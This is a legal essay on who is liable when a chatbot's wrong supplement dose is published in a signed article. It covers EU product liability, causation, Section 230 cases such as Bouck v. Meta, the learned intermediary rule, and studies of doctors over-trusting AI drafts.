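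The companies will argue that the reader was hurt by information. The reader never ran any software, but read a static page and acted on a number, as readers of the horseradish column did. If chatbot makers were strictly liable whenever somebody copied their output, the company that drafted a dose would be strictly liable for it while the publisher that printed it would not. The directive's treatment of files for 3D printers offers this argument some support. Legislators classed those files as products because they control a machine directly, whereas an article has no effect until a person decides to follow it.

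The reader can answer that the claim against the company is about the chatbot, which malfunctioned when it produced the dose. The article is information, so the writer isn't strictly liable for it, but it was only the means by which the harm reached the reader. The recitals recognise that software can cause damage "through its execution". They also give the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as an example of a service that counts as part of a product, so a product can evidently be unsafe because of the information passing through it.

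The text of the directive seems to favor the reader's argument, at least for someone who used the chatbot directly. If wrong output always counted as mere information, the inclusion of AI systems would mean very little for chatbots, which produce hardly anything else. The answer is less certain for a signed article, because each edit makes the published text less like the software's output. A writer who only took an idea from the chatbot and wrote the rest has produced information in the ordinary sense, but one who pasted a wrong dose unchanged has left the defect intact. The exclusion of information appears in the recitals and not in the articles, so judges can use it to interpret the word "product" but are not bound by it. The Court of Justice of the European Union will probably have to decide the question.

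### When the decision to publish breaks the link

The company will say that the writer caused the injury, whichever claim the reader brings. The reader must first show that the chatbot's error made a difference. The error made no difference if the writer had already found the same wrong dose on a forum and used the chatbot only to tidy her sentences.

Courts then ask whether the writer's own act was independent enough to replace the company's as the legal cause. American lawyers call such an act a superseding cause, and English lawyers call it a new intervening act. Both systems look mainly at whether the act was foreseeable. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a third person's act, even a negligent or criminal one, doesn't excuse a careless defendant if the likelihood of that act was one of the hazards that made the defendant careless.

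New York's highest court applied similar reasoning in *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980). A contractor had left a roadworks site poorly protected. A driver who had neglected to take his epilepsy medicine had a seizure and crashed into the site, and hot liquid enamel badly burned a worker. The contractor blamed the driver, but the court held that a jury could still find the contractor liable, because a car entering the site was the very danger that a proper barrier should have prevented.

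English courts have applied a foreseeability test to repeated words, a situation closer to republication. In *McManus v Beckham* (2002), the owners of a memorabilia shop alleged that Victoria Beckham had told customers that a signed photograph of her husband was a fake. Newspapers reported the story. The Court of Appeal let the owners pursue her for losses caused by the coverage, because she might be responsible if she realised, or should have realised, that others would probably repeat the damaging part of her remark.

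Under these tests, a writer who copies an answer without checking it should not usually break the causal link. People use chatbots to write articles every day, and the companies know it. A company that sells a blog-writing tool with a button for posting the result can hardly claim it didn't expect publication. Publication is a little less predictable when a general chatbot answers a private question about the user's own diet, but many private questions come from people who are writing something.

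The company has a stronger defence if the writer caused the error or knew about it. If she mistyped 500 milligrams as 5,000, the chatbot's answer was harmless and she is responsible for the injury. If she realised that the dose was dangerous and published it to attract attention, most courts would probably treat her decision as the cause. She may also have provoked the dangerous answer, for instance by insisting that the chatbot ignore the usual limits. The Hamm judges expressly left open whether a company is responsible for errors that a user provokes with loaded questions.

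The deleted warning is the company's best point in the invented case, and two New York decisions about altered machinery are relevant to it. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine to speed up production, and the machine crushed a young worker's hand. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for a machine that somebody else had made dangerous, even if it could have foreseen the alteration. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a 17-year-old lost his hand in a meat grinder after somebody had removed its guard. The same court held that a manufacturer might still have to warn users about the danger of removing a guard, particularly if it knew that customers often did so.

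The company will rely on the resemblance between the writer who cut the warning and the employer who cut the gate. But the moulding machine was safe until somebody altered it, whereas the chatbot's dose was already far too high, and cutting the warning made a dangerous answer worse. Under the recitals to the EU's new directive, a warning similarly can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A company whose chatbot gave a harmful dose would therefore find it difficult to argue that the answer was acceptable until the writer cut the warning.

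A reader's claim against the AI company is harder to win when the advice has passed through more hands. In *Knightley v Johns* (1982), a careless driver overturned his car in a road tunnel. A police inspector forgot to close the entrance, then sent two officers back through the tunnel against the traffic, and one of them was hurt in a collision. The English Court of Appeal held that too much had gone wrong in between for the driver to be liable to the officer. Similarly, suppose the wellness writer publishes the dose, another site rewrites her article and drops the unit, and a podcaster reads it out as a daily amount for children. A parent who follows the podcast would have been harmed by a mistake that began with the chatbot, but Article 13(1) would not be enough for the claim to succeed. It prevents a company from reducing its liability because others contributed to damage that its defect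 helped to cause. The parent would first have to show that the defect was still a cause of the injury despite the later changes.

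## Internet immunity for companies and for people who repost

In the United States, a reader injured by online advice can lose a lawsuit before any court considers whether somebody was careless. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating online services and their users as the publisher of someone else's content. The law is best known for protecting companies like Facebook and Google, but because it also covers users, the wellness writer might try to rely on it too.

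### Publishers and bookshops

Before the internet, liability for defamation depended on how much control a person or company had over a text. Newspapers and book publishers chose and edited what they printed, so they could be liable for a false statement even if nobody had warned them, as the California Supreme Court's *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006) explains. Bookshops, libraries and newsstands, known as *distributors*, were liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that a text was defamatory, because no bookseller can read everything on the shelves.

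Online services did not fit this scheme well. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court in New York considered a claim that Rumorville, a gossip newsletter about journalists, had defamed a competitor. An outside firm supplied the newsletter to CompuServe's subscribers. CompuServe had no opportunity to read each issue before it appeared, and the judge compared the service to a newsstand. CompuServe was not liable because it had not known about the statements.

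A New York state court reached the opposite result in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995). An anonymous user of Prodigy's "Money Talk" bulletin board had accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud in a share offering. Prodigy had content guidelines, software that screened for offensive words, and volunteers who could delete posts. The judge ruled that this control made Prodigy a publisher. Under that reasoning, a service that removed some abusive posts risked liability for those it missed, while a service that did not moderate at all was safer.

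### What Section 230 changed

Congress passed Section 230 largely to reverse the Prodigy decision. Under its main provision, courts can't treat a "provider or user of an interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". An information content provider is any person or company "responsible, in whole or in part," for creating or developing online information.

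Section 230 mentions publishers but not distributors, so for a while it seemed possible that the bookshop rule had survived. *Zeran v. AOL* (1997) concerned a hoaxer who posted adverts for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran received many abusive calls and complained to AOL repeatedly. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that AOL was immune even after his complaints. The judges reasoned that if a complaint could make a service liable, services would delete anything that anyone objected to. Most courts have followed *Zeran* and apply Section 230 to negligence as well as defamation.

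The words "in whole or in part" limit the protection, since two parties can be responsible for the same content. *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'* (Villanueva, 2026) summarises the leading case, *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The Ninth Circuit held that a flat-sharing site was not immune for the discriminatory questions it made users answer, because it had contributed materially to what made the profiles unlawful. It was immune for what users wrote in an open comments box, where it did not prompt them to discriminate. A website can therefore be immune for only some of the content on a page.

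This protection, which lawyers call immunity, is a defence that the defendant has to establish, as Judge Richard Seeborg of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California stated in a ruling about Meta, *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint* (2026). In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit decided that a company that loses this argument at the start of a case can't appeal immediately. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that services will have to fight long and expensive lawsuits before they learn whether they were protected. This gives injured readers bargaining power, including against a blogger who can't afford a trial.

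### Why AI companies are probably not covered

A company that writes something is its content provider, and a chatbot's answer looks like something the company has produced. *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (Brown, 2026) reports that Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, has said it "will not be a defense" for content ChatGPT creates. Justice Gorsuch made a similar point during a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, saying that AI can generate poetry and polemics, which goes beyond "picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting" existing content. The statute uses those words to describe software that a protected service may provide. His remark was not a ruling, and the court decided that case without interpreting Section 230.

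The argument for immunity is that a language model only rearranges what other people wrote, since its answers depend on training text and prompts that come from others. The law professor Jess Miers argued for immunity in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023), disagreeing with the policy scholar Matt Perault, who regarded ChatGPT as a co-creator of its output. A related argument is that these tools are neutral. A tool that writes whatever its users request works the same way for honest and dishonest people, as the lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter point out, and courts have protected neutral tools before.

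Eugene Volokh, another law professor, has the better answer in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT*. Everybody writes with words that other people have used, and someone who copied each word of an accusation from a different web page would still have composed the accusation. Volokh also notes that immunity for AI companies could leave a defamed person with nobody to sue, whereas a person defamed on a social network can usually sue whoever wrote the post. Miers herself now describes AI companies as at least partial creators of the output, and she told Brown that a new immunity designed for generative AI will eventually be necessary.

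A product's design could still affect immunity. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) describes a spectrum from search engine to creative engine. A system that only quotes existing pages is close to Google's search snippets, which the Sixth Circuit protected in 2016, but most chatbot answers are at the creative end.

The company would have a reasonable claim to immunity if the wrong supplement dose came from a health forum that its chatbot quoted accurately and linked to, but almost none if the chatbot produced a number that no source contained. The company has to establish the defence, so it would presumably have to show where the number came from. That may be impossible for an answer drawn from billions of pages of training text.

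AI companies also argue that the First Amendment protects their models' output. That argument could weaken a Section 230 defense, because output that counts as the company's own speech is hard to describe as somebody else's information. The Third Circuit used similar reasoning in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a case about the app's recommendations to a child, but a New York appeals court rejected that approach for Meta's algorithms in 2025. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) describes both cases and notes that lawsuits over chatbots have so far mostly involved design, negligence and defamation, not Section 230. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (August 2026) describes Section 230's application to recent generative AI products as still unsettled in the courts.

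### Bouck v. Meta

The ruling that has come closest to settling it, *Bouck v. Meta Platforms*, concerned adverts. The plaintiffs said they had lost money on shares in China Liberal Education Holdings in a "pump and dump", a fraud in which scammers talk up a share and then sell their own holdings. Adverts on Facebook and Instagram appeared to show celebrities and financial experts offering stock tips. One used Savita Subramanian, a senior strategist at Bank of America, and advertised "95% accuracy". People who clicked ended up in WhatsApp groups, where the scammers persuaded them to buy.

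Meta argued that the scammers had supplied the adverts. The plaintiffs replied that Meta had helped make them with three of its advertising tools. One chose the format and layout, and another mixed the advertiser's images and text into new combinations. The third, Advantage+ Creative, used generative AI to write text and produce images. According to the complaint, the scammers used these tools to deploy many versions of the adverts, including at least 86 featuring Subramanian.

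On March 24, 2026, Judge Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning. He relied on an experiment by a Reuters journalist, who asked the tool for an advert about making 10% weekly returns. The tool added lines of its own, including an invitation to start earning "steady weekly income with our proven system". Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have written such things without the scammers' "inspiration", but said "that language is still the creation of Meta".

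He dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, on the same day. Those plaintiffs alleged only that Meta's algorithms had spread the fraudulent adverts, and he held that Section 230 protects a company that circulates content the scammers made themselves.

The *Bouck* plaintiffs also had to show that Meta knew about the fraud, because they accused it of aiding and abetting. Seeborg thought a jury could infer this because the adverts were "facially ridiculous" and had still passed Meta's review. Meta answered that its review was largely automated, which he called confounding because Meta had chosen to use software. *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026) argues that this punishes a company for automated review when it might have done no review at all. That seems right as far as the review goes, and it resembles the problem that *Prodigy* created.

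Seeborg let the claims for negligence and unjust enrichment proceed too, although the losses were purely financial. Volokh doubts that California law allows the negligence claim.

On June 11 Seeborg dismissed the whole case on a different ground. The Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998 blocks most large class actions that use state law to sue over false statements connected with buying or selling nationally traded securities. Meta argued that the plaintiffs had overcome Section 230 by attributing the false statements to Meta, and that this made the case the kind the Act blocks. Seeborg agreed, and added that the claims would fail anyway if the statements had not mattered to the decision to buy. Eric Goldman's blog post *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* calls this a familiar "switcheroo", in which plaintiffs escape Section 230 and then lose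 on other grounds. In July another ruling from the same federal district followed the June decision in two similar cases.

The dismissal did not withdraw the March reasoning, which Goldman reads as suggesting that Section 230 has little application to new text a model produces. That reasoning is still one trial judge's view of unproven allegations, and it doesn't bind other courts. The 1998 Act is a serious obstacle for thousands of subscribers who want to sue together over an AI-written stock newsletter. It wouldn't stop an individual investor from suing alone, and it is no obstacle to the reader of the supplement article, who bought no shares.

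### Can someone who posts AI text claim immunity?

Ilena Rosenthal, a women's health activist, posted someone else's article in two internet newsgroups. The article attacked doctors who campaigned against alternative medicine. The doctors sued her for defamation and said she had kept posting such material after one of them warned her that it was false. A lower court thought she could be liable as a distributor who had been warned. The California Supreme Court disagreed in *Barrett v. Rosenthal*, holding that the immunity for a "user" covers individuals who post on a website or newsgroup, even after a warning. The judges admitted that this had troubling implications but thought any change was a matter for Congress.

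If an AI company is the content provider of its chatbot's answer, a person who posts the answer unchanged seems to be in much the same position as Rosenthal, because she is a user and the text came from another provider. Volokh accepts the general rule that people who copy text meant for the internet into their own posts are immune. On this view, a reader who shows that the company created the dose also strengthens the writer's argument that she did not.

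No court appears to have decided whether this works for AI text. What follows is inference from cases about human authors.

The wellness writer's immunity depends largely on her prompt. Goldman has suggested that the law might treat the model and the user who prompts it as "some kind of co-creators". A co-creator has no immunity, because anyone responsible "in part" for creating content is a provider of it. But prompts vary in how much they contribute. If the writer only asked how much of the supplement an adult should take, she contributed nothing to the error, and her question resembles the neutral comments box in *Roommates.com*. If she had asked for an article promoting very large doses, the danger would have come partly from her. *Bouck* helps her a little, because Seeborg attributed the AI's wording to Meta even though the scammers had prompted it.

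The writer must also show that the company "provided" the answer in the legal sense. In *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), a handyman emailed a museum security newsletter to say that a lawyer owned art stolen by the Nazis. The editor published the email, though the handyman said he had never expected it to be published. The Ninth Circuit held that the editor was immune only if a reasonable person in his position would have thought the email was meant for publication online. AI companies know that people publish chatbot answers and generally allow it, so this condition should be easy to meet, though it would be harder if the company's terms forbade publishing medical answers.

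Editing is a bigger problem for the wellness writer. The *Batzel* judges thought minor changes did not make the editor an author, and *Roommates.com* confirmed that a website can correct spelling or trim for length without losing immunity. But *Roommates.com* also gave the example of an editor who deletes "not" from a message saying that somebody did not steal a painting, and who loses immunity because the edit creates the libel. The wellness writer's edit falls between these examples. The dose was already dangerous, so she didn't create the error, but she removed the sentence most likely to stop a reader from acting on it. A court could reasonably decide that she contributed materially to the harm. The *Barrett* judges did not have to say when editing goes too far, because Rosenthal had changed nothing.

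In most areas of law, signing a text is strong evidence that the signer has adopted it. But Section 230 depends on who created or developed the information, and signing a text does not create it. The case that best supports the writer is *Jones v. Dirty World* (2014). A gossip website published users' posts about a teacher, and its operator added his own approving comments. The trial judge held that he had adopted the posts. The Sixth Circuit reversed, holding that endorsing a post does not make someone its creator.

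That is a real obstacle for the reader, but neither the operator in *Jones* nor Rosenthal had pretended to be the author. When a writer puts her own name on a chatbot's answer, the claim that she wrote it is her own information, and so is a line calling her a certified nutrition coach. Courts apply Section 230 separately to each piece of information, so she would have no immunity for these statements. The reader would be safest building the case on them, for example by alleging that he took the dose because a supposed expert claimed to have worked it out. Section 230 is more likely to bar a claim that rests only on the wrong number.

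Judges may also be reluctant to protect someone who hid the source. Volokh defends immunity for hosts partly because people can recognise a blog post as its author's speech and not the hosting company's. Readers of an AI-written article with a human byline can't tell who wrote it. However, the statute doesn't require people to credit the source, so a judge who reads it literally might still protect a plagiarist.

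Section 230 does not guarantee that the reader can recover damages from either defendant. The writer could be immune because the company created the dose, and the company could defeat the negligence claim on the evidence, as OpenAI defeated the defamation claim in *Walters*.

A business that generates its own articles has a weaker case for immunity. CNET said it designed its AI engine internally, so the articles the engine generated had no obvious "other" provider. A publisher that licenses a model could point to the developer. But if the publisher wrote the standing instructions, chose the topics and had editors rework the drafts, it would struggle to show that it had no part in creating the articles.

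A paying subscriber may also be able to sue over a broken promise. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), the Ninth Circuit allowed a woman to sue over Yahoo's promise to remove fake profiles of her, because the claim depended on that promise, not on Yahoo's role as a publisher. A coach who promises a plan "checked by our pharmacist" but sends unchecked chatbot output has arguably broken a promise in the same way.

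Some courts have also begun to read the statute more narrowly. In April 2026, Massachusetts's highest court ruled against Meta in a case about Instagram. The Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230* (2026) says the decision severely limits Section 230 in that state, or perhaps eliminates it. The case was about a platform's conduct, so the ruling's effect on individuals who repost text is uncertain.

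### Printed books and the shops that sell them

Section 230 applies to interactive computer services and to information provided through them. A writer who prints a dose recommended by a chatbot in a paperback, or a magazine that runs it on paper, therefore has no real claim to immunity, even if the statute would have covered the same words on a blog. Ordinary publishing law applies instead, including the protection in *Winter*. Section 230 probably covers email newsletters, since courts have applied it to people who forwarded emails.

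Amazon both hosts other people's content and sells physical goods. If it hosts an e-book or a product description that somebody else wrote, it has a good argument for immunity, even after a complaint. A paperback is different because the advice reaches the reader in a physical product that Amazon sold and shipped. Courts have sometimes denied Amazon immunity as a seller of physical goods. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court let a woman sue over an exploding laptop battery because her claim was about Amazon's part in the sale. Henderson and colleagues cite the case as an example of conduct that Section 230 does not cover.

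That probably won't help someone poisoned by a mushroom guide. The battery was a defective product, but *Winter* holds that a book's ideas are not a product. The reader would have to rely on the old distributor rule and show that Amazon knew, or should have known, that this particular guide was dangerous. Amazon requires authors to tell it about AI involvement, but knowing that an AI wrote a book doesn't mean knowing that the book is dangerous. A detailed complaint from a mycologist would be much better evidence. If Amazon's own AI summarised the guide as "reliable for beginners", the summary would be Amazon's information under the reasoning in *Bouck*.

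### The European hosting exemption

EU law is closer to the bookshop rule. Under Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, a 2022 regulation on online services, a company that stores information for its users is not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about. For damages claims, it must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it knows, it must remove the content promptly or lose the exemption. Zeran's complaints would therefore have mattered much more in Europe. Under Article 7, services don't lose protection just because they voluntarily look for illegal content, which addresses the *Prodigy* problem.

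The exemption covers only hosting services. Unlike the American law, it doesn't protect users, so a European wellness writer who posts a chatbot's answer can't invoke it for her own article. A chatbot company would also struggle to describe an answer its model has just generated as information a user asked it to store. The Munich judges took a similar view when they treated Google's AI summaries as Google's own statements and held the company responsible for them.

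Websites that host signed AI articles are usually covered if they stay neutral. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice held that an online marketplace loses the exemption if it plays an active role, such as by helping sellers improve or promote their offers. A platform whose AI tool rewrites a seller's health claims seems to do this. European judges could use this reasoning to reach a result like the March ruling in *Bouck*.

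A reader who reports a dangerous dose may not get it removed, because the host only has to act against illegal content, and a mistaken dose in an article is often lawful to publish, however harmful. An unlicensed medicine or a doctor's stolen identity is easier to report. Online marketplaces can't use the exemption against consumer protection claims if they led an ordinary buyer to think that they, or a trader under their control, supplied the product.

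The Act also requires very large platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", a concept Villanueva criticises as broad and poorly defined. Users can claim compensation for damage caused by a breach of the Act, but one person's injury would be difficult to trace to a general failure of risk assessment.

England has kept a similar hosting exemption from earlier EU law. It also has a statutory version of the distributor defence for defamation, which protects someone who was not the author, editor or publisher, took reasonable care and had no reason to suspect a libel. A person who prompts a chatbot, edits the answer and posts it under her own name would struggle to meet even the first condition.

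## When a qualified person in the middle relieves the maker

In most of the United States, a drug company has to warn doctors about the risks of a prescription drug but does not have to warn patients. The doctor decides what to prescribe and what to tell the patient. Lawyers call this the *learned intermediary* rule. If a doctor, adviser or columnist passed on a chatbot's answer, the AI company might argue that the same rule should protect it. Courts developed the rule for drugs and medical devices, so the company would be arguing by analogy.

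### The polio vaccine

In May 1970 a nurse at a county clinic in Mission, Texas, gave eight-month-old Anita Reyes two drops of oral polio vaccine with no doctor present. About two weeks later Anita developed polio, which paralysed her from the waist down. A jury decided that the live virus in the vaccine had caused the disease and awarded $200,000 against the maker, Wyeth Laboratories. Wyeth had packed a leaflet warning of the danger with every vial. The nurse had read it but did not warn Anita's mother, because the clinic's nurses did not pass on such warnings.

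Wyeth argued on appeal that it had done enough by warning the health department. In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories*, Judge Wisdom (1974) accepted the general rule behind this argument, that the maker of a prescription drug has to warn only the doctor. Prescription drugs are complicated, he wrote, and a doctor can weigh a drug's dangers against a particular patient's needs, making "an individualized medical judgment bottomed on a knowledge of both patient and palliative". The maker of an over-the-counter medicine, by contrast, has to warn the people who buy it.

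Wyeth lost anyway, because nobody at the clinic had made that judgment about Anita. Such clinics gave the vaccine to everyone who came in, and Wyeth had reason to know it, since its own expert witness agreed that this was common knowledge in the industry. Wyeth therefore should have warned the parents itself or made sure the health department did. A company can't rely on the rule just because someone with medical training handled its product.

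### What the rule covers

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, set out the modern version in section 6(d) of the *Restatement (Third) of the Law of Torts* (1998). A maker must give reasonable warnings to health-care providers "who are in a position to reduce the risks of harm". The maker must warn the patient directly if it knows or has reason to know that the providers will not be in that position.

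The rule applies only to claims about warnings. A patient who takes a contaminated pill can still sue the maker, however well it warned her doctor. Similarly, a chatbot company might use the rule to answer a claim that it failed to warn about wrong doses, but not a claim that it designed the chatbot badly or never tested it on dosing questions.

Makers can still be liable under this rule, as Groban (2024) explained for California's highest court in *Himes v. Somatics, LLC*. Michelle Himes alleged that electroconvulsive therapy had caused permanent memory loss and brain damage, and that the device's maker had not warned her doctor about those risks. Groban wrote that a maker owes patients a duty of care and fulfils it by warning their doctors adequately. If a doctor doesn't pass on an adequate warning, the patient can sue the doctor but not the maker. If the warning was inadequate, she can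 sue the maker, and she doesn't have to prove that a better one would have changed her doctor's recommendation. She can instead show that the doctor would have passed on the better warning and that a prudent patient would then have refused the treatment, even though the doctor still recommended it.

The rule is fair largely because it moves responsibility to somebody the patient can sue, but the reader of a signed article may not be able to sue its writer. If a court excused the chatbot company because the wellness writer had received a warning, then followed *Winter* and held that the writer owed her readers no duty, the hospitalized reader would have no claim against anyone over the missing warning.

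### When the company reaches patients directly

Courts have made exceptions where the doctor's part in the decision is small. In 1985 Massachusetts's highest court required makers of contraceptive pills to warn users directly, partly because women often choose the pill themselves and may discuss it with a doctor only once a year.

New Jersey's highest court made an exception for advertising in a case about Norplant, a contraceptive that doctors implanted under the skin of the upper arm. Wyeth advertised it on television and in magazines such as *Glamour*. Women who had used it alleged that Wyeth promoted its convenience in the adverts but left out the side effects, including pain and scarring when a doctor removed the implants.

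O'Hern (1999), in *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories Inc*, held that a company that advertises a prescription drug to consumers can't rely on the rule without qualification. He listed four reasons for the rule: courts did not want to undermine patients' trust in their doctors, they assumed the doctor would decide, companies had no practical way to reach patients, and the information was too complicated for laypeople. He thought advertising had removed all of them except possibly the last. Drug companies spent $1.3 billion on consumer advertising in 1998, so they could hardly say they had no way to reach patients.

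Few courts have agreed. In the same year, the Fifth Circuit applied the ordinary rule to the same implant under Texas law. Shook, Hardy & Bacon (2007), a law firm that defends drug companies, knew of no other court that had accepted the advertising exception by then. But O'Hern's reasoning suits chatbots better than drug adverts. Somebody who sees an advert for a prescription drug still needs a doctor to prescribe it, whereas a chatbot answers a question about a dose immediately, and the company can build a specific warning into that answer.

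### AI behind the doctor and AI in front of the patient

*Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) describes two main ways that AI advice about prescription drugs now reaches patients. Software in a hospital's records system may flag a drug interaction or suggest a dose to a doctor, who decides what to do. The learned intermediary rule may then protect the developer from claims that it failed to warn the patient. Or a patient may ask a chatbot directly, in which case the reason for that protection disappears because no clinician stands in between. Etkin and Joralemon consider it unsettled whether strict liability, negligence or some other theory would then apply.

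Patients already act on advice they get directly from AI. Etkin and Joralemon cite a 2024 survey of 2,406 US adults, 21.5% of whom had used ChatGPT for health information. Nearly a third of those users had changed their medication because of its answers.

An article under a human name resembles both arrangements. A person stands between the AI and the reader, but she usually isn't the reader's doctor, and the reader may get exactly the text the chatbot would have given him. Wisdom insisted on a judgment about the individual patient, which suggests that courts should treat most such articles like direct advice.

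Etkin and Joralemon are more concerned about the patient's own doctor. They argue that ordinary malpractice law may come to require doctors to ask whether a patient has taken advice from a chatbot. American clinicians already have to ask about supplements under a national patient safety standard, so a routine question about what the reader is taking could reveal the excessive dose. The question about chatbots would not, because the reader believes his advice came from a wellness writer and would honestly answer no.

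Even a doctor in the middle may not be able to do what the rule expects. Etkin and Joralemon cite Tschider's *Healthcare AI's Unlearned Intermediaries* (2025) for the objection that a doctor can't meaningfully act as an intermediary if the system's reasoning is opaque to her. She can learn from a drug's label which patients are at risk and why, but an AI's recommendation may come with no reasons, or with reasons that did not produce it.

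*From "assistant" to "autonomous"* (Xu, 2026) makes a similar argument. The rule assumes that the doctor is well placed to judge the risk, but Xu thinks the developer is better able than a busy doctor to detect evidence the model has invented. In Xu's hypothetical case, a model recommends 5 mg of the blood thinner apixaban twice a day for an 82-year-old who weighs 58 kg and has poor kidney function, and it cites guideline language that does not exist. The drug's prescribing information calls for half that dose when a patient meets at least two of three criteria, and this patient meets all three. The doctor approves the higher dose, and the patient suffers a severe bleed.

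This example also exposes a weakness in the objection. The doctor could have caught the mistake by looking up apixaban, without understanding the model. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, and rely on trials and labels instead. Opacity is a much bigger problem when there is nothing to check the output against, as with a risk score that software has calculated from a scan. A supplement dose is more like the apixaban dose, so the chatbot company could reasonably say that anyone with the right training would have caught the error.

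According to a chapter in the *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law* (2024), most American courts have hesitated to apply product liability to developers of healthcare software, apparently because the software only makes recommendations and the doctor decides. The chapter suggests this could change as hospitals adopt systems that doctors can't understand.

*A New Intermediary* (2025), an article by the law firm Winston & Strawn, asks whether an AI that advises patients directly could be a learned intermediary, which would protect the drug maker from liability. An AI seems a poor substitute for a doctor here. A patient can sue a doctor who fails to pass on a warning, but with a chatbot she would have to sue the company behind it, which will often deny that it owed her any duty.

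European law protects AI companies less than American law does. Xu notes that EU countries have no exact equivalent of the American rule, and Article 13(1) of the new product directive would stop a company from paying a patient less because a doctor was also careless. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), a case about a broken hip implant, the English High Court accepted that a surgeon's role could be relevant to whether a product was defective, but it did not adopt a fixed rule.

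### How often professionals catch the errors

The rule relies on a trained person to notice when something is wrong. Experiments suggest that she often won't, especially if she has come to trust the system.

One of the clearest results comes from an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. A hospital would probably soon stop using a real product that was wrong this often, so the experiment is a poor guide to everyday error rates. But the radiologists made these mistakes even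 though they were trained to read mammograms and had the images in front of them.

Written advice gives a reviewer less to go on. In *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), six cancer doctors in Boston answered questions from invented patients, first by themselves and then by editing GPT-4 drafts. The doctors judged that the draft risked severe harm in 11 of 156 assessments (7.1%) and death in one (0.6%). Most of the dangerous drafts misjudged how urgent the problem was, which a reader might not notice if the medical facts looked right.

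The doctors changed little when they edited GPT-4's drafts. Their own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited versions 160. The edited replies were also much closer in content to the drafts than to the doctors' own replies. Chen and colleagues concluded that doctors might be adopting the model's assessment, not just its wording. They did not count how many dangerous passages remained after editing, so the experiment shows that drafts influence doctors but not how often a harmful reply would reach a patient.

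Other research supports this. In a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, described in the 2026 review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong AI advice made participants less accurate than they were without any advice. The review adds that non-specialists and junior trainees are more likely to accept wrong advice, and that explanations don't reliably help and sometimes make people trust a wrong recommendation more. This weakens the case for answering Tschider's objection by making AI systems explain themselves.

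Human review can still work well. *For the record*, another 2026 review, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. This is an easier task, however, because the reviewer can compare a transcript with what somebody said. The paper also found that omissions are particularly hard to spot, which matters for published advice because the dangerous error may be a missing warning.

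Doctors also don't seem to send AI drafts without checking them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) found that doctors in live pilots seldom used the drafts, and that nearly all of those they did use needed editing. Shryock, in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, reports a 2026 Dartmouth study of 146,000 real patient messages, in which the AI drafts often ran too long, left out follow-up questions and included inaccurate medical details that the doctors had to catch. But a doctor can easily trim a long draft without catching a wrong dose.

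Current models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4 did in 2023, which makes harm less likely overall, but a reviewer who has approved 200 good drafts in a row may be less ready for a bad one. In Dratsch's study, radiologists were misled by wrong AI suggestions after seeing only ten correct ones.

Patients can use these findings against an AI company that says it reasonably relied on a doctor to catch its errors. The findings help the doctor less, because malpractice law compares the doctor with a careful one, and a careful doctor who knows that people trust these tools too much has a reason to check more thoroughly. Jurors may be more sympathetic to the doctor. The *Research Handbook* describes an experiment with 2,000 laypeople, who mostly thought a doctor should not be liable for following an AI's unusual recommendation, even when it injured the patient.

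### A test for people who pass on AI advice

The reasons behind the rule, together with the experiments, suggest four questions about anyone who stands between an AI company and a reader:

- Does she have training in the subject?
- Does she know the individual reader?
- Did the company warn her adequately about this kind of error?
- Could she realistically have caught it?

If all the answers are yes, the company has a fair argument that warning her was enough. A signature alone should not satisfy a court, just as the nurse's licence did not help Wyeth. Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Automation* that meaningful oversight in hospitals requires real competence and independence as well as a human in the loop. No American court has adopted the test set out here. One objection to using it outside medicine is that the law requires a doctor's prescription for certain drugs,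 so the maker knows a doctor will normally be involved. The maker of a chatbot has no such assurance, because people can publish its answers without consulting a professional.

A doctor who signs a message to her own patient comes closest to the original rule, because she has the training and either knows the patient or can read his records. California's AB 3030 gives similar weight to her review by not requiring an AI notice once a licensed provider has read the message.

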